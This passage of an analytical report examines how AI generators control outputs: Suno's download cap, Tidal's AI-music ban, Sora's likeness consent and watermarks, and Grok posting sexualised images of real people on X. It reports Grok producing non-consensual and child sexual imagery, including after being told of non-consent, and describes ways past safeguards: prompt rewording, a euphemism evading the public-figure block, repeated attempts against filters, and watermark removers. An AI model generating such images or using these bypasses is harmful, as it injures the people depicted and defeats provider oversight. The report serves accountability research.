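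| Free | $0 | about 300 | 7 in a lifetime | close to 0% |
| Pro | $8–10 | 500 | 20 a month | 4% |
| Premier | $24–30 | 2,000 | 60 a month | 3% |

At least 96% of the songs a subscriber can make therefore have to stay on Suno, apart from exports through Studio and paid extras. People often generate many versions of a song and keep one, so the limit is less restrictive than it sounds. Pro subscribers who make 25 versions of each song can still download the one they choose each time.

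The cap has a much greater effect on anyone who wants to export everything. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, or about 2.7 million in a 30-day month. Before September, 1,350 Premier accounts could have made and downloaded that many. With 60 downloads each, 45,000 accounts are needed, costing $1.1–1.35 million a month. Since a distributor can send one file to many services, the same accounts could also supply Spotify and Apple Music.

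But 45,000 accounts is only a little over 2% of Suno's paying subscribers. If all 2 million were on the cheaper plan, they could download 40 million songs a month within the cap, roughly 15 times what Deezer receives. The cap could sharply reduce AI uploads if most come from a few people exporting thousands of songs each, but it will do almost nothing if they come from hundreds of thousands of hobbyists releasing two or three songs a month.

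The cap also raises the price of a downloaded song to 40 to 50 cents on either plan, up from two cents or less for a subscriber who used every credit. Ingham asked Udio's chief executive about a fraudster who uses a thousand generic pop songs to draw $2,000 a month from Spotify. Downloading that many songs from Suno would take 17 Premier accounts for one month and cost about $500. The songs would earn that back in eight days, and the fraudster could then cancel the subscriptions and keep the files.

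A price of 50 cents would matter more if streaming services caught the songs quickly. In this example each song earns about $2 a month, so the fraudster would lose money on any song removed within a week. Under the old limits, one day's income would have covered a song's cost.

The Studio exemption could undo most of the download cap's effect. If a Premier subscriber can open a finished song in Studio and export it from there, only credits limit the number of downloads, and the number of accounts needed to supply Deezer falls from 45,000 back to 1,350. Exporting songs one at a time is tedious, but fraudsters who use bots to play songs could presumably automate the exports too. Suno says it made the exemption to protect professional work, and a producer exporting dozens of fragments for one track would find the ordinary cap unreasonable. A limit on complete songs exported from Studio might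 have protected those users while leaving less room for fraud.

Paid extras let users exceed the download cap for a fee, and whether this weakens the cap depends on the price. At $5 a song, the extras would be useless for fraud, but at 10 cents they would make bulk export cheaper than buying more accounts. Suno earns money on every extra download, so its interest here differs from Universal's.

Free accounts may be another gap. If every new account came with seven downloads, someone could open a thousand accounts and download 7,000 songs. According to Mubert's page, only accounts opened before 3 September received the seven downloads, which would prevent this, but Suno's own FAQ doesn't mention that restriction.

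None of this affects harm that requires only one copy. Someone who wants to circulate a cruel song about a classmate needs one download, and even the free plan offered seven.

### AI uploads before and after the cap

If the cap worked, streaming services should have received fewer AI tracks after 3 September. Deezer has published figures on this for longer than any other service. In the spring of 2026 it was receiving about 75,000 AI tracks a day, or 44% of its uploads (The Fader, *Tidal cracked down on AI music*, 2026). By 21 July it was receiving 90,000 a day (RTL, *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour*, 2026), and AI tracks had just passed half of daily uploads for the first time (Belfiore, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, 2026).

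In October Deezer again gave a figure of nearly 90,000 a day. The company may have repeated a number from before the cap, because the running total in the same announcement ran only through August.

Better evidence comes from Tidal, a smaller streaming service owned by the payments company Block. On 24 November, Tidal said that 43% of the tracks it had received over the previous 90 days were wholly AI-generated (Giella, 2026, *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*). About 82 of those days fell after the cap began. On 6 November, two months into the cap, the share was over 60%.

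Tidal hasn't published a share for the months before September, so Deezer has to serve as the comparison:

| Period | Service | AI share of new tracks | AI tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Deezer | 44% | about 75,000 |
| July 2026 | Deezer | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |
| Late August to 24 November 2026 | Tidal | 43% | not published |
| From 9 December 2026 (forecast) | Tidal | not published | 80,000–85,000 |

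The forecast is the number of submissions Tidal expects to reject each day under its new ban. Comparing two services with different detectors is risky, but they seem to receive about the same amount of music. Deezer's spring figures imply a total of about 170,000 new tracks a day, and Tidal's forecast and AI share imply about 190,000. If the services are comparable, daily AI uploads in the autumn were at most about a tenth below their July level, so the cap doesn't seem to have caused a collapse.

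The cap may still have had some effect, because other changes at the same time could have hidden it. The most important is probably stockpiling. Suno announced the limits 24 days before they began, and until then subscribers could download everything they had made. Someone who had used a full Premier allowance for a year would have had 24,000 songs, which would take 33 years to download at 60 a month. Anyone who saved that many in August had enough to upload for years, so the cap wouldn't have affected them by November.

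Demand was also growing. Deezer's daily count rose by a fifth between the spring and July, so a flat count in the autumn might mean the cap stopped further growth. Soon after the cap, Suno released a new generation of models, which gave people a reason to make more songs. The distributor Believe, which in April had blocked music made with Suno, became a partner at about the same time.

*DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit* (Smith, 2026) reports that Universal sued DistroKid, a distributor that many independent musicians use, on 15 September, and that by October DistroKid was removing tracks from streaming services. The removals were also reducing the amount of AI music on those services, so a fall that autumn could have been due to DistroKid and not to Suno's download limits.

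Apple may have the data to settle this. It has run its own AI-music detector since March 2026, six months before the cap, and can identify which tracks came from Suno. According to PayAuthors' *Apple asks a court to quash Suno's deposition subpoena* (2026), Apple has given Suno and the labels a list of these tracks with play counts, for use in their lawsuit. Monthly counts of new tracks from Suno and from other generators would be especially useful. If Suno's count fell and the others' rose to match, that would mean bulk uploaders had switched to a substitute, as the argument for Warner's choice predicts. If Suno's count didn't fall even in 2027, when some stockpiles should have run out, the cap would be too loose.

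### The labels ask DistroKid for its records

Suno can count downloads, but it doesn't track where songs go afterwards, so Universal and Sony want that information from DistroKid. On 14 October 2026 they asked a federal court in Manhattan to make DistroKid comply with a September subpoena, according to Nehrkorn (2026), in *Universal und Sony wollen DistroKid zur Herausgabe von KI-Daten zwingen*.

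The labels want monthly figures for the tracks DistroKid checked with its AI detector, the tracks it flagged and the royalties the flagged tracks earned. They need these to answer Suno's main defence, that training on their recordings was fair use. American courts weighing fair use consider whether the copying harms the market for the original work, so evidence that AI songs take plays and money from human artists would help the labels. DistroKid had refused to hand over any documents, arguing that its data had nothing to do with how Suno trained its model.

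According to the motion, DistroKid delivered nearly 12 million tracks between March and September to one large streaming service, which the labels don't name. That is about 65,000 a day, including both AI and human music, and more than all other distributors combined. *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,743 verified AI tracks, which found that 92.8% came from Suno and that DistroKid had distributed 77.6% of those. The sample is small, and it probably under-represents fraudsters, who have good reason to avoid verification.

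DistroKid told Houghton that it was only a third party in the Suno case and would cooperate with the legal process. Boles (2026) reports in *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* that DistroKid asked a Delaware court on 4 December to dismiss the claims in Universal's separate lawsuit, and called the charge that it lacks adequate filters "flat-out wrong". Houghton notes that DistroKid's recent clean-up has sometimes removed real musicians' work.

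Because Suno allows downloads, two of the world's largest record companies have to go to court to find out how many Suno songs one distributor handled. Suno's new marks may make this easier in future, but they're missing from songs people downloaded before Suno introduced them.

DistroKid also lets customers upload unlimited songs at no extra charge. Suno's cap may therefore be the only per-song charge a bulk uploader faces in generating songs and putting them on streaming services. A small fee for each upload would have a similar effect and would also cover songs from every other generator, but human musicians would have to pay it too.

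### Tidal's ban

From 9 December 2026, Tidal will delete wholly AI-generated tracks, reject new ones and forbid distributors to send them. It expects to remove about 29 million songs by early 2027. Music that a person made with some help from AI can stay. Bandcamp, a shop for independent music, introduced a ban in January, but Tidal is the first major streaming service to do so.

The company had tried a milder policy first. In June it began labeling wholly AI-generated tracks and stopped paying royalties on them, as Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music* reported. AI tracks kept arriving, which is unsurprising because an uploader who sends a song to every service at once has no reason to leave out the one that doesn't pay.

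*TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) reports that about 27 million tracks on Tidal, or 6.3% of its catalogue, carry the AI label, and that 94% of them came from Suno. Most of these were presumably made before the cap, so the figure is weak evidence about whether users have since switched to other generators.

Houghton also reports that 96% of the labelled tracks had no plays in the previous three months. Deezer believes that people upload AI music mainly to commit fraud, but a fraudster earns nothing from a song that no bot plays. Many uploaders may just be amateurs hoping for an audience. Tidal's figure isn't conclusive, since fraudsters had no reason to run bots there once it stopped paying in June. But it suggests that counting uploads exaggerates the harm to other musicians, at least on Tidal.

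A ban at the streaming service can stop songs from any generator, including an open-weight model that no company controls, but it depends entirely on detection. Tidal uses a detector from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French music research institute. Ircam Amplify claims that the detector finds AI tracks with 99% accuracy and mislabels fewer than 0.02% of human ones. Tidal's catalogue must contain about 400 million tracks without the AI label. If the detector scans them all, an error rate of 0.02% would wrongly mark up to 80,000 human recordings for deletion. Boles (2026), in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*, found no report of an appeals process.

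Larger services have so far preferred to filter tracks. According to Giella, Spotify said in October that it had removed 75 million AI tracks and kept another 50 million spam tracks out of its recommendations, but it still accepts AI music. Until more services follow Tidal, Suno's users can release their 20 or 60 songs a month on almost any other service.

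## OpenAI's Sora app: control over likenesses inside the app and over videos outside it

OpenAI's video app Sora let most users take their videos elsewhere, so it wasn't a walled garden in Udio's sense. OpenAI instead tried to control whose face and voice people could put into a video, and to make copies recognisable after they left the app.

OpenAI launched Sora on 30 September 2025, at first by invitation and only for iPhones in the United States and Canada. Users typed a short description and got a ten-second clip with sound a few minutes later. They could send the clip to friends or post it to a feed much like TikTok's, where other people could remix it by changing the prompt. The app reached a million downloads in five days, faster than ChatGPT had, according to Broderick and Bumas in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*.

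### Lending a likeness

Sora's consent feature, first called "cameo" and later "characters", let people lend their face and voice to other users. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) explains that people had to authenticate themselves by following a series of instructions, which made it harder to register somebody else. They then chose who could use their likeness, from four settings listed in OpenAI's *Characters*: only me, people I approve, mutual followers, or everyone. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the model's safety document, says OpenAI would block videos of all other real people, including public figures.

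At first, Sora users could control who used their likeness but had little control over how it was used. 9to5Mac reported that people made videos of users expressing political views those users opposed. OpenAI added restrictions in early October, and users could eventually write instructions such as never to show them in violent or political scenes.

Living people had to opt in before Sora users could depict them. The dead could not register, and OpenAI initially let users depict historical figures without anyone's consent. After users made what the company called "disrespectful depictions" of Martin Luther King Jr., it agreed to let estates request a person's exclusion, as Fortune (2025) reported. This left families responsible for opting out, and an estate would often learn that it needed to only after a video was already circulating. NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) notes that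 OpenAI acted only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union.

### One withdrawal, step by step

Suppose Maya lets her mutual followers use her likeness, and a colleague, Tom, makes a clip of her drunk at work.

1. Tom's prompt names Maya's character. Her settings allow him to use it, so Sora makes the clip and stores it as a draft. Maya can already see the draft, and Tom can't download it.
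2. Tom publishes the clip. He can now download it, with a visible mark.
3. Maya sees the clip and withdraws Tom's permission. Sora should refuse his next prompt that uses her likeness.
4. Maya also deletes the clip, which she can do although Tom made it. If anyone has remixed it with her still in it, she can delete those versions too.
5. Tom has already saved a copy and posted it on TikTok. Maya can ask TikTok to remove it, but nothing she does in Sora affects that copy or the one on Tom's phone.

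Of these controls, only the ban on downloading drafts keeps a video inside the app. It gives Maya a chance to delete the clip before Tom can save it, but she has to look in time, and Tom can publish and download it within a minute. Her right to delete therefore protects her well against a thoughtless friend who might leave a bad joke in the app, but poorly against someone who sets out to humiliate her.

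Tom might not need to publish the video to get a copy outside the app. The Verge's *OpenAI made a TikTok for deepfakes* reported that the app was supposed to prevent screen recording, but he could still film the draft with a second phone.

*Consent as Continuing Governance* (Ren, 2026) treats a likeness licence as revoked if the system blocks requests made after the withdrawal. Step 3 meets that standard, and Sora went further by letting Maya delete old videos. Ren also tested five multimodal chatbots as gatekeepers, giving them an explicit rule and a record of what the person had permitted. They approved none of 540 requests that lacked valid permission, including requests made after a withdrawal. Blocking future uses may therefore be fairly easy once a provider keeps good records, though checking a licence is simpler for a chatbot than for a video generator whose users disguise their prompts.

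Meta has adopted similar rules for Vibes, its feed of AI videos. According to Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, a person featured in a video can view and delete it, even if it is an unposted draft.

### What went with an exported video

OpenAI relied on three tools for recognising Sora videos outside the app. The first was a visible Sora logo that moved around the picture. The second was signed metadata in the C2PA format, also known as Content Credentials, which records the tool that made a file and lets software check that nobody has altered the record. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) described the third as internal image and audio search tools that could trace a video back to Sora "with high accuracy", but the company gave no error rate.

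Only the logo was visible to ordinary viewers. The metadata was useful only if a platform or a person read it. The search could in principle recognise a copy without the logo or metadata, but only OpenAI could run it.

Not every exported video had the logo. Around 11 October 2025, less than two weeks after launch, Roboin Blog (2025) reported that the logo had disappeared from videos that subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month plan, made from text prompts. This apparently included videos they had made earlier. OpenAI kept the logo on Pro videos that showed real people, except for those containing only the subscriber's own character. Videos that developers generated through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs use its models, had neither a logo nor C2PA metadata. OpenAI barred real people from API videos altogether, according to its developer guide, *Video generation*.

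| Who exported the video | What it showed | Visible logo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | anything allowed | yes |
| Pro subscriber | no real people | not always, from about 11 October 2025 |
| Pro subscriber | only the subscriber's own character | not required |
| Pro subscriber | somebody else's character | yes |
| Developer using the API | no real people | no |

These rules gave the most protection to people who had lent their likeness. They did much less to prevent false news, because a fake report about a rigged election needs only an invented newsreader and invented officials. Someone could pay $200 to publish such a report without the logo, if the filters let the prompt through.

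When the Sora app launched, OpenAI promised a visible mark on "all outputs". By March 2026, in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), it promised one on "many outputs", though the mark now included the creator's name.

People who checked the metadata got inconsistent results. The Washington Post found it on the clip it tested in October 2025. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, reported finding it only on Pro downloads that lacked the logo. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* may explain some of the inconsistency. Its reporter found that Sora's download button preserved the metadata, but that right-clicking on the video and choosing "Save as" produced a file without it. A user could therefore remove the metadata by accident and easily not notice.

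### How long the marks lasted

OpenAI allowed users to download Sora videos, so a watermarked clip could appear on TikTok without anyone bypassing its controls. The more important leak was of copies without the watermark. By 7 October, a week after launch, half a dozen websites offered to remove it. 404 Media tested three of them for its article *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, and each removed the watermark within seconds. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, called this predictable, because people had offered the same service within hours of earlier releases. He still thought companies should keep using watermarks, because they identify videos shared by people who don't bother to remove them.

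The metadata often disappeared without anyone trying to remove it. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a Sora video, confirmed that it contained C2PA metadata and posted it to eight large platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the metadata. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to see. One clip per platform is a very small test, but chance is unlikely to explain the same result on all eight. Several of the companies, including Google, Meta and TikTok, belonged to the coalition behind the C2PA standard.

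Larger tests suggest that labelling has since improved, at least for OpenAI's content. In autumn 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169, about a third. It repeated the test in 2026 with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary by a news-industry standards body, says that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the content from OpenAI's models.

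That result is much better than the Post's, but the test used files that Indicator had just made. A platform that relies on metadata can't read it in a screen recording of a clip. In May 2026 OpenAI announced an invisible watermark for its images. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* explains that such a watermark can preserve a signal when metadata is lost.

Viewers may still believe a Sora video is real when its logo is intact. In *OpenAI's Sora*, a report for the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) found three Sora videos that people had cited as proof that police pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters. The videos got millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many viewers seemed to believe them even though all three still had the logo. Some viewers may not have noticed the logo or known what Sora was.

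A mark also can't show that the person in a video agreed to appear. In another part of Ren's experiment, the chatbots approved none of 29 requests to use someone's picture without permission. When the request included a record stating that the picture was AI-generated, they approved 5 of 30. All the pictures showed the same researcher, so this is only a pilot. But a platform that treated "made with Sora" as a sign that a video was harmless could make the same mistake about Tom's clip of Maya.

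### False news and the filters

Rubinson and Chomnalez also tested how easily people could make false news with Sora. On 14 October 2025 two NewsGuard analysts took the 20 most recent false claims in the company's database, after leaving out six about named public officials, whom Sora was supposed to refuse to depict. They typed in each claim and, if Sora refused, tried up to two other wordings. Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them at the first attempt. The 16 included all five claims that came from Russian influence operations.

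The videos Sora made in the test included one of a Moldovan election official destroying ballots and one of a toddler in the custody of American immigration officers. The test measured what Sora would make, not whether anybody would believe or share it. Removing the logo took about four minutes with a free tool and left some blurring in its place.

OpenAI's own tests had much better results, mainly because they measured something else. In the system card, OpenAI reports testing the filters with thousands of prompts designed to defeat them. The share of unsafe outputs blocked ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. The six categories tested include political persuasion that breaks OpenAI's rules, but not false news reports.

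The filters blocked 98.4% of sexual content using a real person's likeness. That is a good result for one attempt, but a determined user can make many. If each attempt independently had a 1.6% chance of getting through, a user who made 50 would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI could suspend the account long before the fiftieth. Still, because a single copy can cause this kind of harm, it matters a good deal that Maya could see Tom's drafts and that Tom couldn't download them.

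OpenAI could also close a loophole once it knew about it. On 10 October the analysts got a video resembling President Zelensky by asking for "Ukraine's wartime chief", but five days later the same request failed on several user accounts.

### How many Sora videos spread elsewhere

Nobody seems to have published a count of Sora videos on other platforms. The app didn't show engagement totals either, so Broderick and Bumas searched YouTube by hashtag. In the first half of December 2025, only 20 videos tagged #sora or #sora2 had at least a million views. This count excludes untagged videos, and anyone trying to pass a clip off as real had a good reason not to tag it. One clip of a woman proposing to a stranger on a train got almost 5 million likes on TikTok, where it had no watermark. The security specialist Rachel Tobac cited it to 404 Media as an example of Sora content fooling people.

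Spreading the videos took little effort. A Fast Company reporter built a YouTube channel of fake Sora clips in about half an hour, at no cost, and got 21,400 views in less than a week. 404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* described an account on X that had posted dozens of such videos since mid-October, although OpenAI's policies forbade them.

OpenAI was in the best position to measure how common Sora videos were on other platforms. It could have run its search tools on a random sample of popular videos from TikTok or YouTube and published the share that came from Sora, but it doesn't appear to have done so. It didn't offer the public a version of the search either. When NewsGuard tested whether chatbots could recognise Sora videos, OpenAI's own ChatGPT failed on 92% of them, according to The Decoder.

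### Why OpenAI wanted videos to travel

OpenAI had a commercial reason to let videos leave the app. Broderick and Bumas argue that it designed Sora to work with rival apps, since every clip reposted on Instagram or TikTok was free publicity, even though the views went to a competitor. The logo served publicity as well as safety, because it showed viewers which app to download. Blocking exports would have protected Maya better, but it would also have hidden the product from most of the people OpenAI hoped to attract.

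This may explain why OpenAI controlled videos of real people more tightly than the rest. A person whose face ends up in an embarrassing clip can complain, sue or leave the app. An unmarked fake news report mostly harms people who have never used Sora, while OpenAI earns money from the Pro subscribers who want videos without a watermark.

Letting users export videos didn't keep the app popular for long. According to estimates that Broderick and Bumas cite, people downloaded the iPhone version nearly 2.7 million times by the end of October, 1.9 million times in November and 1.5 million times in December. Including the new Android version, downloads were about 3.3 million in November and 3.2 million in December. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports a 45% fall by January. Hu had blamed Udio's low play counts on its refusal to let users export songs. Sora allowed exports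 and its downloads still fell, so export restrictions can't be the only reason people lose interest in an AI service.

### Disney and the closure

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The licence was to last three years, and according to Laughing Place's *OpenAI to Shut Down Sora App, Bringing Disney Deal to an End*, Disney+ would have shown a curated collection of the resulting videos. This approved route out of the app would have been stricter than the download button, because someone would have chosen each video before subscribers saw it, but it would not have stopped users from making unsuitable videos. Broderick and Bumas noted that people were already using Sora to make Pixar-style versions of the September 11 attacks.

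The partnership ended too early to provide much of a test of this. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, one day after publishing new safety rules that let users animate photographs of friends and family if they declared they had consent. Disney withdrew, and Axios reported that no money had changed hands. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) described a deal made entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licence fee.

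OpenAI's stated reasons for closing Sora were computing power and priorities. In Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, a spokesperson said that demand for computing was growing and that the Sora researchers would work on simulating the world for robotics. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* cites an internal memo saying that Sora would not move into ChatGPT either, because OpenAI needed the computing power more urgently elsewhere. Neither explanation mentioned deepfakes, so the closure is poor evidence that the likeness controls had failed, although the cost of moderating the app can't have made it more attractive to keep. Later in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company was considering bringing it back.

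The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the end date for the API. *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* urged users to export their videos as soon as possible and said OpenAI would permanently delete their Sora data after any final export window. As at Udio, the coming change encouraged users to take everything out of the service before it took effect. The instructions mentioned no exception for drafts featuring other people, which users previously could not download.

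Closing the app stopped new videos, but it also removed the page where Maya could see every clip that used her likeness. If Tom kept a copy of one, she can no longer use that page to show who made it and when.

Others may also find it harder to trace Sora videos. Anyone can still check a video's C2PA metadata with a public tool if the metadata has survived, because it doesn't depend on Sora's database. But if OpenAI deletes its stored videos and any fingerprints along with the rest of the users' data, its internal search will have nothing to match against a clip that has lost its logo and metadata. The company could delete the videos but keep the fingerprints, which would preserve some tracing and protect privacy better than keeping both, but it doesn't appear to have announced what it will do with them.

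## Grok on X: when the controlled platform is itself public

Confinement rests on the assumption that harm begins when an output leaves the service. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, is a good test of this. For about two weeks around New Year 2026, it posted sexualised pictures of real people on the platform where users had asked for them. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, made Grok and owned X, so one company controlled the generator, the users' accounts and the place of publication. Anyone could save a picture from X, so the outputs weren't fully confined, but much of the harm didn't depend on anyone doing so.

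Grok has a public account on X. A user could reply to a woman's photo, mention Grok and ask it to put her in a bikini, and the edited picture would appear in the same thread, where her followers could see it. Sora had asked people to lend their likeness, but Grok needed only a photo. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. Many were ordinary questions, but at least a quarter asked for an image.

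### The restrictions, one by one

X launched a one-click editing feature on 29 December 2025. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images.

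On 8 January, or 9 January in British reports, X introduced its first restriction, limiting image generation through Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but subscribers' edits were still as public as before.

On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reported that X also blocked the feature in countries where such images are illegal. A block by country presumably depends on where the user is, so on its own it would not protect a British woman if somebody edited her photo in a country with no such law.

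X said at the time that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new rules didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could keep making sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the app still undressed real people.

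Grok could still make sexualised images of people after these measures. In June, researchers were still able to make fake nudes with it, according to Hutchinson's *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material that remained on Grok's own platform. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM [child sexual abuse material] content* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok sexualised pictures of people even after users told it that the people pictured had not consented. These tests show that the edits were still possible, but not how often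 people made them.

### How many images there were

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An image counted as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images, or 65% of the sample, were sexualised, and that 101 of these probably showed children. Scaled up to all the images Grok posted in that period, that is an estimated total of about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

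For a share p in a random sample of size n, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here the margin on the 65% estimate is 0.7 percentage points, or about 31,000 images, either way. The estimate for children is based on only 101 cases, so its range is proportionally much wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

These margins account only for sampling error, not for classifier mistakes or disagreement about whether a swimsuit makes a picture sexual. The Center also didn't say how many of the images were made without consent, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would fit the definition, so the 3 million figure is not a count of victims.

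Others made independent counts. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to search 525,000 images, one for women and the other for sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed one day's output for Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
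| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | sexualised images of anyone | 65%, about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | sexualised images of women | at least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | people in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Oh, for Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | sexually suggestive or nudifying images | about 6,700 an hour |

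The difference between 41% and 65% is far larger than any sampling error and probably comes mostly from the definitions, since the lower figure is deliberately conservative and leaves out men. The lower estimate of 1.8 million images averages about 8,300 an hour, which is reasonably close to Oh's figure. Even this estimate is very large compared with the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted at its peak in 2023, though a video takes more work than a picture.

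The 20,000 images Bouchaud collected came from about 8,500 users, an average of fewer than 2.5 each. The collection was incomplete, so some users certainly made more, but the images don't appear to be the work of a few heavy users. A monthly cap like Suno's would have stopped very few of them.

### Tracing, removal and outside audit

X could easily trace requests, because each was a public post from a particular account and X had its own account records. Outsiders often saw only a pseudonym. Bouchaud found a first name in 27% of the usernames of people who asked for images. Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer consequences".

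Techdirt reported that by July 2026 police had arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them to the American clearinghouse for such material, and that xAI had sued a user. These responses all came after the images had been made. Tracing images to users may deter people who expect someone to act on it, but thousands of users made their requests in public.

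X could also remove any post centrally, but it did so slowly. Bouchaud found most of the content still up on 2 January. On 15 January, a week after the Center's sampling period ended, 29 of the 101 sampled images of children, the most clearly illegal content, were still public. If that share held for all the images of children, about 6,700 were still public. Engadget reported that even after X removed a post, the image could remain available at its direct web address.

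Outside audit worked best because the images were public. Bouchaud collected data on 2 January, and Bloomberg published Oh's count on 7 January, a day before the first restriction. But X had made such research harder. Musk sued the Center in 2023 for collecting data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into sexualised images on the platform.

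The European Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for failing to give researchers data, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026), although a board of national regulators judged the plan inadequate overall (MLex, *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*, 2026). X has six months to carry it out, so better access is due about a year after the episode. That access covers public data, so it won't let researchers count what people make privately in Grok's app.

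EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

### Investigations without a verdict

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It set aside X's duties towards children without making findings on them. X had fixed a flaw in its age checks for pornography, but Ofcom said this was not directly related to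 the reports about Grok. Ofcom has not yet issued even a provisional decision and aims to give another update before the end of the year.

The EU opened its own investigation on 26 January. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission said that the risks "seem to have materialised". It is examining whether X should have sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform. That case was also undecided in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

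Britain's data protection regulator is investigating both X and xAI, and several countries have banned Grok, some temporarily. Some of the people affected have also sued, alleging that Grok made naked images from photos of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*).

### Who can see a picture that never leaves

On 5 January a woman found a sexualised picture of herself on X and wrote, "Immediately delete this." Preventing every download, screenshot and re-recording would not have helped her, because the people whose opinion she cared about might well have been on X already. Yet if X had prevented them all, a provider that measured only leakage would have recorded a perfect result.

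Confinement limits where an output can go, while an audience limit controls who can see it inside the service. A provider can have either without the other. For example, a private chat with a download button shows an output to only one user but lets them take it elsewhere, while a public feed with unbreakable DRM shows it to everyone but keeps it on the platform.

| Setting | Who can see the picture | What blocking copies adds | Who can discover the abuse |
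|---|---|---|---|
| Private | the user who asked for it | a lot, because others see it only if it gets out | mainly the provider |
| Link-only | anyone with the address | less, because people can pass on the link instead | the provider and anyone who gets the link |
| Public | anyone on the platform | little for the person shown, if their friends use the platform | anyone, including that person |

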